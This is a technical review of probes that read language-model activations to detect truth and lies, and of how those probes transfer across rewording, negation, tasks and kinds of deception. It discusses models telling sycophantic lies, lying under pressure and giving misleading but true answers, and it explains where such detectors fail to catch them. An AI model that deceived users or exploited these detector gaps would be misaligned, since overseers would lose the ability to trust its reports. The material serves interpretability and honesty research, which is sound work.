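The remedy depends on why the detector fails. If it fails on the boiling point of water, the language model has almost certainly learned the fact, and the detector has probably learned something specific to cities. Training the detector on a more varied set of labelled statements might fix that. If it fails on the hamlet, the language model may never have learned where the hamlet is, and labelling more statements for the detector won't add that fact to the language model.

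One can separate the two cases by training a new detector on statements like the ones that caused the failure, while keeping the language model unchanged. If the new detector succeeds, the information was in the activations and the old detector didn't transfer. If it fails, either the information is missing or this kind of detector can't extract it.

A truthfulness detector's failure can be hard to interpret because it may come from the detector or from the language model. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a direction fitted to activations from one set of questions had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions of the same kind but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Since the direction was fitted to the original wording, it failed to transfer, and the language model may still have handled the paraphrases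 well.

### Retraining detectors on altered text

Haller and colleagues tested ten language models from four families, including Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. True-False consists of simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. The other three datasets pair each question with one possible answer. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, OpenBookQA questions often require some reasoning, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

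They then altered the text in several ways, making one to five random character edits, inserting stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, negating the statements, reordering the clauses (as in "In India, the city of Surat is"), and machine-translating the text into French and Spanish. For each altered version of a dataset, they trained new probes on five-sixths of the statements and tested them on the remaining sixth, repeating this with a different sixth until every statement had been tested. Because the probes were always trained on text like their test text, the experiment measures separability, meaning how well a probe fitted to one kind of text can tell true from false within it, rather than transfer from one kind of text to another.

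The study measured each version's distance from the pretraining data by its average perplexity. For OLMo, whose pretraining corpus is public, counting word sequences instead gave the same main result.

With Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods (logistic probe, small neural network and P(True)) had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements. AUROC fell as typos, punctuation and reordering raised perplexity, and it fell on the other three datasets too. Haller and colleagues conclude that language models learn shallow knowledge, tied to the wording in their training data.

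Translation and negation, which hardly changed perplexity, fit this pattern less well. Translation still lowered AUROC, while negation lowered it for P(True) but left it about the same for the probes. Earlier researchers had found that detectors trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones. The probes' result on negation suggests that those detectors failed to transfer even though the activations still separated true statements from false ones.

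### What the reported slopes mean

Haller and colleagues summarise each decline with what they call a standardised slope. An ordinary slope *b* depends on the units of both variables. Standardising it means measuring both in standard deviations:

β = *b* × *s*_x / *s*_y,

where *s*_x is the standard deviation of perplexity and *s*_y that of AUROC. With a single predictor, β is exactly the correlation between the two variables, so it must lie between −1 and 1. But the slope reported for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU is −1.76, and for the 70-billion-parameter model it is −5.30. These can't be standardised slopes in the ordinary sense. One possible explanation is that the standard deviations came from a larger pool of results than the points on each line. The 8-billion-parameter model also has a slope of −0.53 on MMLU in another part of the paper, with the same kind of probe, so the choice of topics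 or the scaling may have changed between analyses.

A negative slope still means that AUROC fell as perplexity rose, but its size is harder to use because it doesn't give the amount of AUROC lost. Suppose alterations lower the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.75 for two models, while perplexity rises from 40 to 200 for the first and from 20 to 60 for the second. The second slope is four times as steep, although both detectors have lost the same amount. Larger models usually give text lower perplexity, so this could make them look less robust than they are. On True-False, the neural network probe had a slope of −1.53 for the largest Llama model and −0.43 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Haller and colleagues take this as a sign that scale may make the representations less robust, but comparing AUROC before and after the same alteration would give better evidence.

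Flat slopes are also ambiguous, because they can indicate robust knowledge only if AUROC was high to begin with. Haller and colleagues left their smallest Llama model out of the comparison of sizes because its AUROC started at only 0.59. For Gemma 3 4B, none of the neural network probe's four slopes is more than one standard error from zero. The logistic probe on the same model has a slope of zero to two decimal places on every dataset, with a standard error of zero, which looks more like a failure to train than perfect robustness.

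The same problem affects the results by topic. Across the 57 topics in MMLU, Haller and colleagues did not find that models were more robust on topics that their training text covers well. If anything, the models were less robust on those topics. The slope was −2.04 for high-school world history, where the average perplexity was 8.5, and −0.57 for sociology, where it was 16.0. They infer that adding more text about a topic may do little for robustness.

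This is a weak inference, because the history items were also about ten times as long as the sociology items. Long texts tend to have lower perplexity, and a few typos in a long passage barely raise it, so even a modest fall in AUROC gives a steep slope. Some of the flattest slopes came from topics where AUROC had little room to fall, such as college mathematics, where it started at 0.52. Topic frequency didn't explain the slopes, but the slopes may not have measured robustness well.

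### Other reasons for AUROC to fall

The alterations are supposed to preserve meaning, or reverse it in the case of negation, but they won't always do so. A single wrong letter can turn "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq", which would still be labelled "true". Negation can also leave a true statement true, as with "Some birds can swim" and "Some birds cannot swim".

The effect of wrong labels is easy to calculate. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of *A*, and an alteration gives the wrong label to a fraction ε of the statements in each class. If the detector still judges every altered statement as well as before, its measured AUROC becomes

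½ + (1 − 2ε)(*A* − ½).

With *A* = 0.96 and 5% wrong labels, measured accuracy is about 0.91. With 10% it is 0.87. The detector would seem to have got worse even though it was as accurate as before. Random typos probably don't reverse the truth of 10% of statements, so wrong labels can explain only part of a large fall. Typos more often make a name hard to recognise. In a short sentence about a city and a country, five wrong letters may remove information any reader would need. People could judge the same altered statements, and any fall in their accuracy would show how much of the detectors' decline was unavoidable.

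The information may also survive at a layer or token that the probe doesn't read. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for each probe using the unaltered text, kept that layer for the altered text, and always read the final token. This gives the original statements an advantage. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), which studied probes for malicious prompts, found that ordinary typos strongly change the activations at the affected token, but most of the change disappears within about ten tokens. If truthfulness probes behave similarly, applying them a few tokens later might recover some of the lost AUROC.

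The largest Llama model provides some evidence for this explanation. Its P(True) slope is shallower than its neural network probe's slope on all four datasets, for example −0.37 against −1.53 on True-False. Both methods used the same statements and perplexities, so the narrow range of perplexity can't explain the difference. Unless P(True) started much lower or the two AUROCs were scaled differently, the model could still correctly classify many altered statements that the probe couldn't, which would be a limitation of the probe rather than shallow knowledge. The smaller 8-billion-parameter model doesn't show this pattern, because its P(True) slopes are at least as steep as its probe's.

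Some evidence does favour shallow knowledge. When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, AUROC started higher but fell about as steeply, so the decline isn't limited to facts that the model never knew. Rewording can also cause errors without typos. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make language models answer it wrongly. The paraphrases caused errors on questions that the models had answered correctly before, though less often in larger models. Because the method searches for harmful paraphrases, it shows that they exist but not how often a user would write one.

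Unfamiliar content can have a similar effect. Dies and colleagues asked 21 language models whether statements were true, with 100 other statements placed before the question. When those other statements were about fictional places, the median model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. When the names were newly invented, the figure was 51% to 53%. Retrained probes stopped accepting less than 2%, but in that test the researchers changed only the labels of the other statements in the probe's training data. The activations for the true statements didn't change, so the result doesn't show that a model's representations are stable when unfamiliar text precedes a statement.

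Haller and colleagues altered the text themselves, so their experiment is good evidence that the alterations caused AUROC to fall. It is weaker evidence that AUROC fell because the altered text was further from the pretraining data, since typos and stray punctuation also break words into unusual tokens and can hide information. A more direct test, similar to the CLIP experiments, would be to pretrain two small models on the same facts, one with ordinary text and one with some of the text altered, and compare how well new probes on each model separate true from false statements in altered text.

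## Transfer between sets of true and false statements

If a detector recognises truth, adding "not" to a statement should reverse its classification. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that it often doesn't. Following a method by Azaria and Mitchell, they trained small neural networks on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B for true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. On scientific facts, which they had left out of training, the detectors were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37% to 41%.

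About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have given about 50% accuracy. Accuracy well below that means the activations still carried a useful signal, but the detectors applied it the wrong way round. Figures in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggest one such signal. For plain statements about where cities are, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model assigned to the statement. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A detector that responds to how strongly "Paris" is associated with "France" would be right about most plain statements and wrong about most negated ones.

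Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes without labels, using pairs of a statement and its negation. They trained each probe so that its two outputs for a pair were far apart and added up to about 1. The probes met both conditions but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe was mostly detecting the word "not".

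### A direction that flips under negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions in the space of activations. They approximate the activations for a statement as

*h* ≈ *μ* + *τ* *t*_G + *τp* *t*_P.

Here *μ* is the average for the statement's topic, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Moving along *t*_G, the general truth direction, always leads from false to true. Moving along *t*_P leads from false to true for plain statements but from true to false for negated ones.

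Suppose activations have only two numbers, *t*_G is (1, 0), *t*_P is (0, 2), and we have already subtracted *μ*. We can build a simple probe by subtracting the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. With plain statements alone, this gives the direction (1, 2). With equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the second coordinates cancel and the direction is (1, 0). The probe classifies a statement as true if its score is positive.

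| Statement | Activations | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, plain | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on plain statements gets every negated statement wrong, while the probe trained on both forms gets everything right. The weights (1, 0) also classify the plain statements perfectly, but (1, 2) separates them by a wider margin, so most training methods would produce it. When the training data contains both forms, a linear probe with weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) classifies all four cases correctly only if *w*₁ is more than twice the size of *w*₂, which forces it towards the general direction.

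A few negated examples may not be enough. If a fraction *q* of the training statements are negated, the same recipe gives the direction (1, 2 − 4*q*), and a true negated statement scores 8*q* − 3. The score is positive only if *q* is above 3/8. This may help to explain why Levinstein and Herrmann had little success when they tried to repair their detectors. They added the plain versions of the test facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies, and accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. Those 550 statements were about 3% of the training data. (The figure of 3/8 depends on the invented lengths of the two directions, and their detectors weren't linear, so the calculation is only suggestive.)

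Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of plain and negated statements on six topics, such as cities, chemical symbols and Spanish words. They estimated the directions from all but one topic and tested on the topic left out. Along *t*_G, AUROC was close to 1 for both plain and negated statements. Along *t*_P, it was close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the formula implies. Their own classifier, which uses *t*_G and adjusts the threshold for negation, averaged 93.9% accuracy on unfamiliar topics. Ordinary logistic regression on the same data averaged 94.6%, so balanced training data was enough for new topics and their method gave no further improvement. Their method did help with statements joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from the training data.

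A probe can also use information outside these two directions. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction it found failed on other topics. A detector trained on a single topic may therefore rely partly on clues specific to that topic.

### Negation in later layers and larger models

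Whether a probe trained on plain statements fails on negated ones depends on which of the two directions is longer. If they are at right angles and the probe points along *t*_G + *t*_P, a negated statement's score is

*τ*( ‖*t*_G‖² − ‖*t*_P‖² ).

The probe's classifications are reversed if *t*_P is longer and correct if *t*_G is longer. If the lengths are equal, the score is zero and the probe cannot distinguish true statements from false ones.

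*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports this progression inside one network, Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on plain statements about cities classified other such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they transferred well by the middle layers. At layer 7, *t*_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and *t*_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that *t*_G dominated. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so their account of two equally important directions applies to one stage of the network's processing.

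Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to the language model. They trained probes on plain statements from six topics and tested each on negated statements from the same topic. The probes succeeded on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. The trend is clear, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which includes detectors that would be useless in practice. They also probed Llama-3.1-8B at around layer 12, where the two directions nearly cancel, so probes at a later layer might have succeeded on all six topics.

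Levinstein and Herrmann read the last layer and two others close to it, so the choice of an early layer can't explain their result. Their older model and the small number of negated examples are more likely causes.

### The case for a general truth direction

Marks and Tegmark found transfer between statements that have very little in common. They trained probes on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and on the opposite comparisons, which use "smaller". With the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Including the opposite comparisons improved average accuracy on other datasets unrelated to size. As with negation, the opposites probably cancel a feature that correlates with truth in only one of the two forms. Transfer was also better in larger models.

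They also checked whether the truth probes merely detected probable text. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text could tell true statements from false ones when the true statements were also more probable, but did worse than chance on some datasets where the true statements were less probable. The truth probes must therefore have used something other than probability.

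A further experiment tested whether the language model itself uses the direction. Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the model's activations for a false statement about a Spanish word, then measured how much more probability the model gave to "TRUE" over "FALSE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels the false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it does a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, and subtracting it from the activations for true statements scored 0.97. This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's answers on a topic not used to compute it. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents truth, because a direction computed from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test, despite being a poor classifier of truth.

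A survey of eight probing methods used more varied data, with 18 datasets that ranged from simple facts to the sentiment of reviews. About 1,500 probes were trained on Llama-2-13B-chat, and each was tested on the other datasets. From the thirteenth of the model's 40 layers onwards, only 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of in-domain accuracy, meaning the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself. This threshold is lower than it sounds, because random guessing also recovers much of in-domain accuracy. If the best in-domain probe is 90% accurate on a two-way choice, the threshold is 72% accuracy, and guessing, at 50% accuracy, already recovers 56%. The best of the probes transferred well, recovering about 93% of in-domain accuracy, or roughly 84% accuracy in this example.

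The direction that the probes find depends on the model's trained parameters. When Bao and colleagues replaced the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why pretraining might produce the direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, a model can predict the next words better by tracking whether the text so far is true. They trained a one-layer model on artificial data of this kind. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, and much later began to separate true from false statements along a single direction. This shows one way a truth direction can arise, but not how many topics it would cover in a real model.

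### Seven tasks and their separate probes

The main evidence against a general direction comes from detectors trained to classify a model's own answers as right or wrong. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had language models answer questions from seven datasets, used another language model to mark the answers right or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict the marks. Probes transferred among three datasets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA). For most other pairs, AUROC was substantially lower than for a probe trained on the test dataset, and transfer was especially poor for pairs that included the biology or mathematics datasets. The results were similar at two depths in each of three language models. Azizian and colleagues conclude that language models have several geometries of truth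 that are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

They support this by comparing the probes' weights. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which is close for two directions in a high-dimensional space. The activations in their main experiment have 3,584 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√3584, or 0.017. A cosine of 0.5 is about thirty standard deviations from zero, so only pairs with a cosine far below 0.5 should be called near-orthogonal.

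Imprecise training could also produce a cosine of 0.5. Suppose two tasks share the same truth direction, but limited data leaves each task's probe with a cosine of only 0.7 with that direction. If the probes' errors are independent, the cosine between them will be about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The natural benchmark would be the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of the same dataset.

Even a cosine of zero between two probes' weights wouldn't prove that the tasks differ. If a network stores the same truth signal in two activations, a probe may read either one alone. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, yet both probes give the right answer on every task. This matters for another of the paper's arguments, which uses a training method that sets most of a probe's weights to zero. Most pairs of these sparse probes had fewer than 15% of their non-zero weights in common. When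 several activations contain nearly the same information, such a method tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences in the data can change which one it keeps.

The loss of AUROC is therefore much better evidence than the angles. It persisted when Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, and a more complex detector with 16 expert networks did no better. But a single linear probe trained on all seven tasks performed only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes. In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, this means that λ was small. One classifier with nearly the best possible performance existed for all the tasks, but training on six of them didn't find it. That classifier may have combined seven task-specific detectors rather than represented anything general, since adding up the weights of the seven specialised probes worked about as well.

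Thresholds transferred poorly too. On an unfamiliar task, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A much more cautious way of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

### Whether similarity predicts transfer

Azizian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59 between the cosine of two tasks' probes and how well one probe performs on the other's task, so the cosine accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer. The evidence is weaker than the number of points suggests, because seven tasks give 42 combinations of training and test data but only 21 different cosines. Azizian and colleagues also attribute the failures to the low cosines, which a correlation can't establish. The cosine can't predict transfer to a task without labels, because calculating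 it requires a probe trained on that task.

Similarity in subject and type of question, which can be judged in advance, is a rough guide to whether a probe will transfer. In these experiments, probes transferred between sets of general factual questions. Azizian and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which probes that check a model's reasoning transferred between similar datasets but failed when the type of reasoning changed.

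*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* contains two comparisons where similarity between training and test data is a misleading guide to transfer. In the first, a probe trained on sentences with two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUROC of only 0.57 on sentences with five, although the wording and the required knowledge were nearly the same. A probe trained on the five-city sentences reached 0.82, so the information was available. In the second, a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about where cities are, including negated statements and pairs joined by "and".

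These results track the number of steps needed to check a statement more closely than its subject. Checking a sum with one operation or the location of one city takes a single step. With two cities, the model can check each one without counting, but with five it has to keep count. Tasks with more steps also have longer sentences, so length could be part of the explanation. Not all poor scores on the hardest tasks are failures of transfer, since even a probe trained on equations with three operations reached only 0.59 on such equations under one of the prompts.

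Transfer may therefore depend on how similarly the language model processes two statements. Comparing their words may not reveal this similarity, much as measuring overall distance did not reveal the shortcuts in images.

### From simple facts to exam questions

Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on MMLU. They took 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects and paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. They report that the probes generalised effectively to question answering, despite the change in format and difficulty. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* describes the same results more cautiously, as weaker than the transfer to negated and combined statements.

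A probe could do better on MMLU if it is trained on simple facts rather than on MMLU itself. A language model of this size gets many MMLU questions wrong. If its activations represent a wrong answer as true, labelling that answer "false" trains the probe against the signal it is supposed to find. For statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", the label nearly always matches what the model represents as true. A probe trained on them could learn a less noisy direction, which might outweigh the disadvantage of being tested on unfamiliar questions.

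Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, report mostly strong transfer for detectors of wrong answers. They used four datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each, they trained a small neural network on activations from layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on the other three. They kept the layer fixed because choosing the best one for each test set would have used information about that set. When the detector had the activations for both question and answer, most of the transfer AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.93. In-domain scores, with the best layer for each dataset, were between 0.87 and 0.94. (They also trained a detector on all four datasets and found it strong on each, but that isn't a test of transfer, because every test dataset was part of the training data.)

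Detectors that used only activations from the question still had transfer AUROCs mostly between 0.72 and 0.88. The model hasn't written an answer at that point, so these detectors must be predicting whether it will get the question right, rather than detecting whether an answer is true. They may do this from signs that the question is about something obscure. These predictions are useful for deciding when to consult a stronger model, but their good transfer provides little evidence about whether a general truth direction exists.

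### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between *DRIFT* and Azizian and colleagues comes from the choice of datasets. Both studies used the same Qwen model and found good transfer between TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The failures that Azizian and colleagues found involved biology and mathematics, and *DRIFT* has no separate dataset for either. Three of its four datasets ask short factual questions, and only MMLU-Pro is clearly different. Average transfer between such similar datasets will be higher than between seven tasks that vary more, even if the detectors are equally good.

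Cleaner labels may explain why probes transfer so well between sets of simple statements. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose clear, uncontroversial statements that their models were very likely to understand, whereas the labels for detectors of wrong answers come from another model, which marks each answer right or wrong. But random marking errors can't explain much of the drop in score that Azizian and colleagues measured, because they compared the transferred probe with one trained on the test dataset, and any errors in the test labels lower both probes' scores.

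The amount of training data also differs greatly. TriviaQA and Natural Questions each have more than 90,000 questions in *DRIFT*, while the set of statements about cities has about 1,500. More data would make each probe's direction more precise, which should raise the cosines between probes for related tasks. But a large dataset can't be essential for transfer, since the small sets of simple statements produced some of the best results.

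There is better evidence that a shared format helps transfer. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between open and multiple-choice questions contributed to their weaker results on MMLU-Pro with two other models, although those models also gave few correct answers to train on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* changed the format while keeping the statements and the language model the same. When each statement appeared alone, probes trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly to statements about cities. When an instruction such as "Is the following correct?" preceded every statement in both training and test, their average AUROC was 0.96. A common instruction may lead the model to process both kinds of statement in the same way. However, the same instructions did not produce good transfer to counting.

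The studies also differ in who wrote the statements. In the sets of simple facts, a researcher wrote the false statements, and the language model usually has the information needed to reject them. A model's own wrong answers are mostly ones to which it assigned a high probability, so a detector has to pick up something subtler, such as uncertainty. This may explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes transfer better than those of Azizian and colleagues. It doesn't explain why the results of *DRIFT* differ from those of Azizian and colleagues, since both studies used the model's own answers.

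General and specific directions could also coexist, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes. A probe trained on one dataset would then use a mixture of the two, and only the general part would transfer. The paper cites a 2024 experiment in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly. Azizian and colleagues found that six training tasks were not enough, perhaps because too many clues happen to work on all six.

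## Transfer between kinds of lying

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and researchers can't look up a language model's beliefs the way they can look up facts. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue. But fine-tuning may have made it believe that the sky is green, or the model may produce the words as a reflex, without any belief about the sky. The sentence is the same in each case, so researchers need separate evidence of what the model believes to label it a lie.

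Researchers usually check whether a model has lied by asking it again in a neutral setting. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), one prompt pressures the model to say something false, and three others ask about the same matter without pressure. If the neutral answers agree and contradict the answer given under pressure, that answer counts as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, the benchmark records that the model has no belief. This separates honesty from accuracy, since a sincere mistake doesn't count as a lie.

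*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* questions the method's assumption that a model's beliefs stay the same when the prompt changes. The researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another developer's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They infer that the plain statement had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false answer was not a lie. The MASK scenarios have a different problem, which is that a model may be knowingly writing fiction rather than trying to mislead anyone. Gemini answered one of them with stage directions, as if writing a story, and almost always stopped roleplaying when asked to.

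### Scripted lies and lies a model produces itself

Researchers wrote the sentences in many datasets of true and false statements. The language model only reads these sentences, or the researchers insert them into a conversation as if the model had written them. These scripted lies are called off-policy, and lies the model generates itself are called on-policy.

A model's activations may differ between reading someone else's lie and choosing to tell one, even when the words are the same. While the model reads a false sentence, its activations may show that the sentence is false, but they needn't contain anything that would lead the model to say it. A probe trained on a researcher's scripts can't learn to use a signal that occurs only when the model chooses to lie, and it may also learn quirks of the researcher's writing.

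On-policy lies are harder to collect and label. The researcher can't choose which questions the model will lie about, so the lies may differ from the honest answers in subject or difficulty, and a detector could use that difference as a shortcut. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* deals with this by pairing examples. The researchers asked a model multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics, then asked them again with a user's biography (mentioning a doctorate in mathematics, for example) and the answer the user favoured. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a sycophantic lie (one that flatters or agrees with the user) and paired it with a case where the model kept its original answer. Both cases had the same biography and question, so a detector couldn't use either to identify the lie.

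### An AUROC of 0.28

The same researchers trained linear probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction (such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethics. They also used the sycophantic lies, three existing benchmarks of deception and a dataset with inverted expectations. In the main experiment, on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four and to some of the deception benchmarks, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the inverted dataset. A probe trained on the inverted dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

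A score that far below chance means the probe usually ranks lies below honest statements. It is more informative than a score of 0.5, because reversing the ranking would give 0.72. But someone with only unlabelled data wouldn't know that the ranking needed reversing.

The low score is partly due to how the inverted dataset defines a lie. Its prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements. A false statement then counts as honest and a true one as a lie. If a probe trained on these labels had learned only whether each statement was literally true, it would have the labels of ordinary statements exactly backwards, and its AUROC there would be 0. The actual 0.28 suggests that it learned a mixture of literal truth and something else. (When detectors failed on negated statements, by contrast, the labels had kept their ordinary meaning.)

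The failure on sycophantic lies is better evidence of poor transfer, because the labels there follow a more ordinary idea of lying. The size of the failure also depends on how developers trained the model. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. The researchers infer that this further training makes a model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods.

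### Training on every kind of lie

A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* takes this as confirmation that general truth directions exist, even though probes trained on one dataset often don't find them. But this probe, like the one Azizian and colleagues trained on all seven of their tasks, may only combine specialised detectors, which might not work on a new kind of lie.

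Suppose there are four kinds of lie and the activations have four numbers. For each kind, the number in the corresponding position is 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest statement, and the other three are 0. Training on the first three kinds can produce a probe with weights (1, 1, 1, 0). This probe separates lies from honest statements perfectly on those three kinds, but it gives every statement of the fourth kind a score of 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. Adding the fourth kind to the training data would let the probe detect it, but a fifth kind, marked by a fifth number, would still go undetected. A model with thousands of activations has room for many such separate signals.

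The activations might also include a number that is 0.5 for every kind of lie and −0.5 for every honest statement. If the probe's weights are the average lying activations minus the average honest ones, training on *K* equally common kinds gives each specific number a weight of 2/*K* and the general number a weight of 1. On a new kind, the specific numbers may vary for unrelated reasons. If they vary independently and by the same amount, the noise they add to the score is proportional to 1/√*K*, while the general signal stays the same. Varied training data therefore helps with new kinds of lying if a general signal exists. The probe can do well on the kinds it was trained on with or without a general signal, so telling the two cases apart requires testing it on a kind left out of training.

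The researchers looked for general directions by training a probe on all the datasets, removing its direction from the activations and repeating. They found several directions at right angles to each other that each worked across the datasets. The accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on insider trading. But the probes were trained on labels from every dataset, so each direction could still be a sum of specialised detectors. The researchers suggest this to explain why shifting a model's activations along the general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while shifting them along most of the specific directions strengthened it. However, this test used only factual questions, which may have favoured the specific directions.

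The paper also has a new explanation of when probes transfer. Azizian and colleagues had found that the ordinary cosine between two probes was only a moderate guide to transfer. The newer study weights the cosine by how much the test activations vary in each direction:

cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = (*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B) / √[ (*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A)(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B) ],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure accounts for 98% of the variation in transfer between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The improvement makes sense because directions in which the activations hardly vary can't affect a probe's scores, although they do affect the ordinary cosine.

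The formula also equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B was trained on that data and classifies it almost perfectly, we should expect probe A to do well when its scores agree with B's. So the result explains why ordinary cosines are misleading, but it can't be used to forecast transfer to a new kind of lie, because calculating the formula requires a probe already trained on that kind.

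### True statements that mislead

Deception doesn't require a false statement. For *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that isn't false. For example, a model asked what a hippopotamus eats could answer that it is a herbivore, that it is a carnivore, or that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. The last answer is misleading because it suggests that hippos eat meat.

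Berger trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using either single statements or statements that answered a question in a short dialogue. The table gives the share of each kind of answer that the probes flagged as deceptive. Berger tested each probe in the format it had been trained on.

| Model | Format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Single statement | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
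| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogue | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Single statement | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dialogue | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Single statement | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogue | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

A perfect truth detector used to catch deception would miss all of the misleading truths, however familiar their subject and wording, because they are true. The target has changed from falsehood to deception, and training on more ordinary true and false statements won't fix that, because a misleading truth would get the label "true". Unfamiliar inputs are a different problem, because a lie about an unfamiliar topic should still get the label "false", and training on more varied statements may help a truth detector recognise it.

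Berger's probes trained on single statements flagged misleading truths two to three times as often as honest answers, so they must have responded to something besides falsity. The dialogue probes flagged even more misleading truths, although their training labels were also only "true" and "false". Berger suggests that they may have learned to detect deceptiveness. They may instead have learned to detect answers that don't fit the question, such as the sentence about predators. Mistral's dialogue probe flagged more misleading truths than lies, which fits this second explanation, but it was only 61% accurate on ordinary true and false statements, so its results are weak evidence. Testing the probes on honest but irrelevant answers would help show which explanation is right.

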